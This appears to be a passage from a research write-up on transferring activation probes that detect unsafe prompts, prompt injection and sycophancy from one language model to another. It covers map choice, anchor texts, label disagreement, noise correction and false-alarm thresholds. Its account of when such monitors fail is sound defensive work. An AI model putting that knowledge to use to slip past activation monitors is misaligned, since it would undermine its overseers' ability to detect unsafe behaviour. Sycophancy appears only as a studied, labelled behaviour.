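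"Fit" in the table is the average cosine between predicted and actual activations on neutral sentences not used to fit the map. AUROC is for carried mean differences across the four tasks and all 30 pairs.

| Map | Fit, 600 anchors | AUROC, 600 anchors | Fit, 20,000 anchors | AUROC, 20,000 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.60 | 0.878 | 0.65 | 0.891 |
| Whitened rotation | 0.68 | 0.851 | – | – |
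| Ridge | 0.71 | 0.846 | 0.80 | 0.870 |
| Procrustes with network | 0.66 | 0.853 | 0.77 | 0.868 |
| Network alone | 0.67 | 0.812 | 0.79 | 0.849 |
| Kernel ridge | 0.71 | 0.827 | 0.81 | 0.875 |

Every alternative to Procrustes fits the neutral sentences better but transfers probes worse. Having too few anchors can't be the whole reason, because the pattern persists with 20,000. Part of the alternatives' advantage in explained variance comes from shrinking predictions, which Procrustes can't do and which doesn't harm transfer. With 20,000 anchors, multiplying all the Procrustes predictions by one constant raised their explained variance from 23 to 41 per cent, closing about two-fifths of the gap to the best alternative without changing any AUROC.

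The remaining difference comes from unequal shrinkage. Suppose two models have two matching axes, and activations on neutral text vary a lot along the first but show mostly noise along the second. A regression fitted to this text minimizes its error by predicting the first axis closely and keeping its predictions for the second near the average. It might therefore multiply the first axis by 0.88 and the second by 0.12. A probe with weights (1, 1) would then become (0.88, 0.12), whereas Procrustes would leave it at (1, 1).

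Suppose the means for safe and unsafe prompts differ by 1 along each axis, and the standard deviation within each class is 2 on the loud axis and 0.5 on the quiet one. The quiet axis alone would give an AUROC of 0.92.

| Map | Carried probe | Separation d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | (1, 1) | 2 / √4.25 = 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Regression | (0.88, 0.12) | 1 / √3.10 = 0.57 | 0.66 |

Fitting the regression to neutral text did not require it to preserve the axis that best separates the prompts. Shrinkage lowers the probe's AUROC by changing the balance between axes. A probe that used only the best-separating axis would keep its AUROC, because multiplying all scores by 0.12 does not change their order.

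The factors in this example are the averages that Alpman and Altun measured for ridge regression, which multiplied the highest-variance quarter of the anchors' axes by 0.88 and the lowest-variance quarter by 0.12, a 7.1-fold difference. The highest-variance quarter contained 97 per cent of the variance in the neutral sentences, but 20 per cent of the native TruthfulQA probe and 40 per cent of the native MATH-500 probe lay outside it.

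Two measurements support this mechanism, one more convincingly than the other. With 20,000 anchors, the carried probe's cosine with the target's mean difference was 0.43 for Procrustes and 0.09 for ridge. But with 600 anchors the ridge cosine was higher, at 0.12, even though the AUROC was lower, so the cosine is a poor guide to performance. The separation between the classes, in units of the noise within them, is a better guide. As the number of anchors increased, it rose from 1.74 to 1.96 for ridge, in line with the AUROC, and from 2.05 to 2.17 for Procrustes.

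Procrustes is not always better. Sadeghi and Becker found that ridge and Procrustes carried probes about equally well in 10 of 12 cases. In the other two, where sentiment probes were carried into Gemma-3-12B, retention was 86 and 91 per cent with ridge but 57 and 76 per cent with Procrustes. That model probably stretches its activations unevenly, which a rotation can't reproduce. Murphy and Brostow also found that an unrestricted linear map did slightly better than a rotation, but they fitted it on word directions, not on neutral text.

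### Separating noise from a real difference

Two models' directions can differ simply because each is a noisy estimate from limited data. Suppose each measured direction is the true direction plus a random error that depends on the training texts. If the errors are unrelated, they add nothing on average to the dot product between the models' directions, but they make both vectors longer. The measured cosine is therefore too small:

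measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r_A r_B)

Here r_A is the cosine between directions from two halves of the training set in model A, and r_B is the same measure in model B. Dividing by the square root gives the noise correction that Alpman and Altun used. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives the same correction for comparing two observers.

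The correction works only if the errors in the two models' directions are unrelated. If both directions came from the same half of the texts, an unusual text could push them the same way, and this shared error would look like agreement. Alpman and Altun therefore always compared the source's direction from one half with the target's direction from the other.

On MATH-500, for example, their medians imply a measured cosine of about 0.11. Correcting for noise raises it to about 0.15, and also correcting for the part that 600 anchors can't carry raises it to 0.21.

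| Task | Same-model cosine, γ = 0.3 | Same-model cosine, mean difference | Lost to limited anchors | Corrected agreement, 18 new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 0.09 | 0.97 | 11% | 0.46 |
| XSTest | 0.16 | 0.97 | 16% | 0.30 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.18 | 0.95 | 18% | 0.35 |
| MATH-500 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 30% | 0.23 |

The first three columns of figures cover the original 12 pairs. The last column covers mean differences in the 18 pairs added later, whose source and target always come from different families. All the values are far below 1, which would mean full agreement, so noise in the probes explains little of the disagreement between mean differences.

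Noise is a much bigger problem for adjusted probes. At γ = 0.3, two probes trained on different halves of the same data in the same model are almost perpendicular. The correction is also unreliable at this γ, because it divides by 0.08, which multiplies any error in the measured cosine by about 12.

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied such a correction to correlations between two measures of how difficult images are to learn. In 70 of 100 image classes, the corrected correlations had absolute values above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. Li and Ni recommend correcting only when both reliability estimates pass a significance test. Alpman and Altun required r to exceed 3/√d, which is only about 0.05 for a model with 4,096 dimensions.

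The claim that moving towards the mean difference reduces the real disagreement between models is weak because it relies on the estimates at γ = 0.3. On hh-rlhf, corrected agreement rose from 0.48 to 0.63 in the first 12 pairs but fell from 0.58 to 0.46 in the new pairs. TruthfulQA was the only dataset on which agreement clearly rose in both sets of pairs.

The remaining disagreement may also include errors in the map, because the second correction accounts for directions that the anchors miss entirely but not for directions that the map carries to the wrong place. Increasing the number of anchors to 20,000 raised the average measured cosine by half, more than the missing directions alone would predict. Some of the apparent difference between models at 600 anchors is therefore probably due to a poor estimate of the rotation.

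### When the models disagree about the labels

Labels that describe a model's behaviour can differ between the source and target models. Alpman and Altun tested this with sycophancy, defined here as changing an answer to match the user's stated opinion. They ran four models on 600 prompts built from templates.

They scored the source probe in three ways to separate label disagreement from a lost direction. They first tested it in the source model with the source's labels. Then they kept the activations but switched to the target's labels, so any drop had to come from the labels. Finally, they carried the probe to the target and tested it there, so any further drop came from the transfer.

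The results cover all 300 test prompts and, separately, the shared counter-bias prompts, where the user's opinion contradicts the answer both models would otherwise give.

| Prompts | Probe | Source model, source labels | Source model, target labels | Target model, target labels | Loss due to labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter-bias | Mean difference | 0.913 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 98.3% |
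| Shared counter-bias | Logistic | 0.907 | 0.715 | 0.527 | 51% |
| All 300 | Mean difference | 0.781 | 0.758 | 0.707 | 31% |
| All 300 | Logistic | 0.822 | 0.695 | 0.624 | 64% |

The first score also equals the average for native probes, because each model serves equally often as source and target.

On the shared counter-bias prompts, two models gave the same label 70 per cent of the time. Much of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement. This disagreement over labels caused almost all of the mean difference's loss. The carried direction predicted the target's behaviour about as well in the target as the original direction did in the source. A better map would hardly have helped, because the probe had learned which prompts sway the source model rather than the target.

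With all 300 prompts, kappa rose to 0.53, and the transfer accounted for 69 per cent of the mean difference's loss. Many of the added prompts are probably easy to agree on, because a model can't change its answer to match an opinion it already shares. Label disagreement then accounts for less of the loss.

Neither percentage is precise. The total loss on all prompts was only 0.074, and the 95 per cent interval for the part due to transfer runs from 0.001 to 0.101. On the shared counter-bias prompts, that interval runs from −0.045 to 0.043, so the transfer could account for about a third of the loss. The prompts also cover only 32 different claims. The logistic probes had clear losses from both causes.

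Moderate disagreement about labels doesn't prevent good transfer. In Sadeghi and Becker's trivia experiment, the models' "unknown" labels agreed with kappas of 0.56 to 0.65, and carried probes kept 89 to 96 per cent of the native probes' above-chance AUROC.

The same three scores could help explain failures elsewhere. When Bakker and Louizos carried a probe for correct mathematics solutions to GPT-OSS-20B, it failed, although the target's native probe worked. The two models may solve different problems, and testing the source probe against GPT-OSS's labels would show how much this contributes to the failure. The same difference could also explain failures on weak target models.

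### Anchor texts that miss the property

A map learns only from differences that appear in its anchors. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on prompt injection, where Alpman and Altun trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. They replaced the 600 encyclopaedia sentences used as anchors with an equal mix of prose, code, conversations and non-English text in ten languages. They also tried the code, conversations and non-English text separately.

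| Anchors | Four main tasks, mean difference | Prompt injection, mean difference | Prompt injection, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 encyclopaedia sentences | 0.878 | 0.781 | 0.835 |
| 5,000 encyclopaedia sentences | 0.888 | 0.849 | 0.913 |
| 600 mixed texts | 0.880 | 0.887 | 0.944 |
| 600 code samples | 0.881 | 0.792 | 0.821 |
| 600 conversations | 0.866 | 0.884 | 0.923 |
| 600 texts in ten languages | 0.878 | 0.899 | 0.941 |
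| Up to 600 unlabelled texts from the test domain | 0.902 | 0.914 | 0.956 |

Native logistic probes score 0.944 on the same test, so the mixed anchors removed essentially all of the transfer loss. They also did better than a set of encyclopaedia sentences more than eight times as large. Most of the apparent difference between the models therefore came from a gap in the anchors.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the test has only 116 prompts. For logistic probes, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.020 to 0.249. The mixed anchors made little difference on the four main tasks, and using only conversations as anchors lowered the TruthfulQA score from 0.806 to 0.778. A mixture is safer when the owner doesn't know what texts the probe will run on.

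Anchors from the test domain also help regression. Alpman and Altun fitted a ridge regression that predicts the source probe's score from the target model's activation, rather than mapping whole activations. With encyclopaedia sentences as anchors, it scored 0.850 on the four tasks, against 0.878 for Procrustes. With texts from the test domain, the two methods were about equal, at 0.903 and 0.902. This fits the shrinkage explanation, because those texts vary along the directions the probe uses. The drawbacks are that each probe requires its own regression and the source model has to process the new texts.

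The anchors don't have to match exactly across models. When Bakker and Louizos hid the anchors' identities, their matching algorithm paired only about a fifth of them correctly, yet the probes kept more than 90 per cent of their original AUROC. Many of the wrong pairs were presumably similar texts.

Better anchors may not help with much longer texts. On the long documents that Alpman and Altun tested, native probes trained on short prompts scored 0.77, hardly better than carried ones, so the transfer caused little of the poor performance. A word-frequency classifier scored 0.84, which shows that the documents contained a usable signal. An untested explanation is that the probes use only the activation at the last token, where an instruction thousands of tokens earlier may have little effect.

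### Thresholds set on the wrong prompts

Carried probes flagged 31 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts when the threshold was set on benign prompts from the injection dataset, and native probes flagged nearly as many. A new map would not have fixed this, because XSTest's safe prompts contain alarming words and score higher than ordinary benign prompts in all of these models.

The solution is to set the threshold on safe prompts like those the probe will be used on. Alpman and Altun repeatedly split XSTest's 250 safe prompts at random, using one half to set the threshold and the other to check it.

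| Target false-alarm rate | Median actual rate | Exceeded in 5% of cases | Unsafe prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 4.5% | 70% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 10.2% | 81% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 17.1% | 90% |

Only the last column measures detection. Achieving the intended rate does not show whether the probe is good. Even a random score would flag about 5 per cent of the second half, because both halves come from the same set.

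A low false-positive target also needs many safe prompts. With 125 prompts, a 1 per cent threshold depends on the one or two highest scores. A stricter method that guarantees an average false-positive rate of at most 1 per cent had to use the highest score as the threshold, which reduced the share of unsafe prompts caught to 48 per cent.

A displacement of the activations, like the one that Seneque and colleagues reported in Phi-4 Mini, could also upset an old threshold.

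### Averaging several source models

If each source model has its own peculiarities, averaging several carried probes should cancel some of them. Alpman and Altun rotated the mean differences from several models outside the target's family into the target, scaled each to length one and averaged them. The table gives medians over six targets.

| Task | One source | Average of sources | Native | Share of gap closed |
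|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.967 | 0.976 | 0.980 | 46% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.808 | 0.821 | 0.865 | 44% |
| MATH-500 | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.780 | 38% |

On hh-rlhf, one source was already within 0.01 of the native probe. The percentages are medians over individual targets, excluding targets where a single source beat the native probe, so they can't be calculated from the other columns.

The gains in AUROC are small, typically between 0.006 and 0.018, although they close about 40 per cent of the gap. For XSTest, an interval that allows for the small number of models includes zero. Most of the benefit came from adding a second family, and a third added less than 0.004.

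A simple model predicts gains in agreement of about the right size. Suppose each model's direction consists of a part that all models share and an unrelated part of its own. If any two models have a corrected agreement of m, the average over k sources should agree with the target by

k m / √(k + k(k − 1)m)

With three sources and the values of m from the 18 new pairs, agreement should rise by 0.10 to 0.12. The measured rise was 0.07 to 0.13. Under this model, adding sources can never raise agreement above √m, because the part specific to the target remains. For TruthfulQA, that limit is about 0.59.

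Averaging also requires the same labelled data to have been run through several source models, so someone who has deleted the data and kept only one probe can't average.

### A sequence for diagnosing a failed transfer

These results suggest an order for checking possible causes of failure. The first three checks need labelled examples from the target network, which could also be used to train a probe directly on that network. A full diagnosis is therefore most worthwhile when one map has to transfer many probes. The diagnosis also assumes ordinary use, so deliberate attempts to evade a probe need separate tests.

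1. **Train a native probe and test it on the same data.** If it also fails, the property may be hard to read from that layer, or the test data may differ too much from the training data, as with the long documents. If it works, continue.
2. **Compare the ranking with the alarms.** If the carried probe has a good AUROC but too many false alarms, keep the direction and reset the threshold on at least a hundred safe prompts from the new setting.
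3. **Check whether the models share the labels.** For a property of the model's behaviour, test the source probe on source activations with the target's labels. If the score is already low, a better map is unlikely to help, and the probe needs target labels.
4. **Carry the mean difference as well as the original probe.** If the mean difference does much better, the original probably relied on quiet directions. First check that the mean difference works in the source, since it can be almost useless there.
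5. **Change the anchors before making the map more complex.** Try a mixed set of texts, or unlabelled texts from the new setting if the source model can process them. Then compare Procrustes with ridge regression, especially if the target is a Gemma model.
6. **Average probes from a second model family, if one is available.** Expect a small improvement.
7. **Measure the disagreement that remains.** Split the training data in half and correct the cosine for noise, but only if the two halves give similar directions within each model. If agreement is still low and the carried probe still performs badly, the models probably represent the property differently, and a native probe is the better choice.
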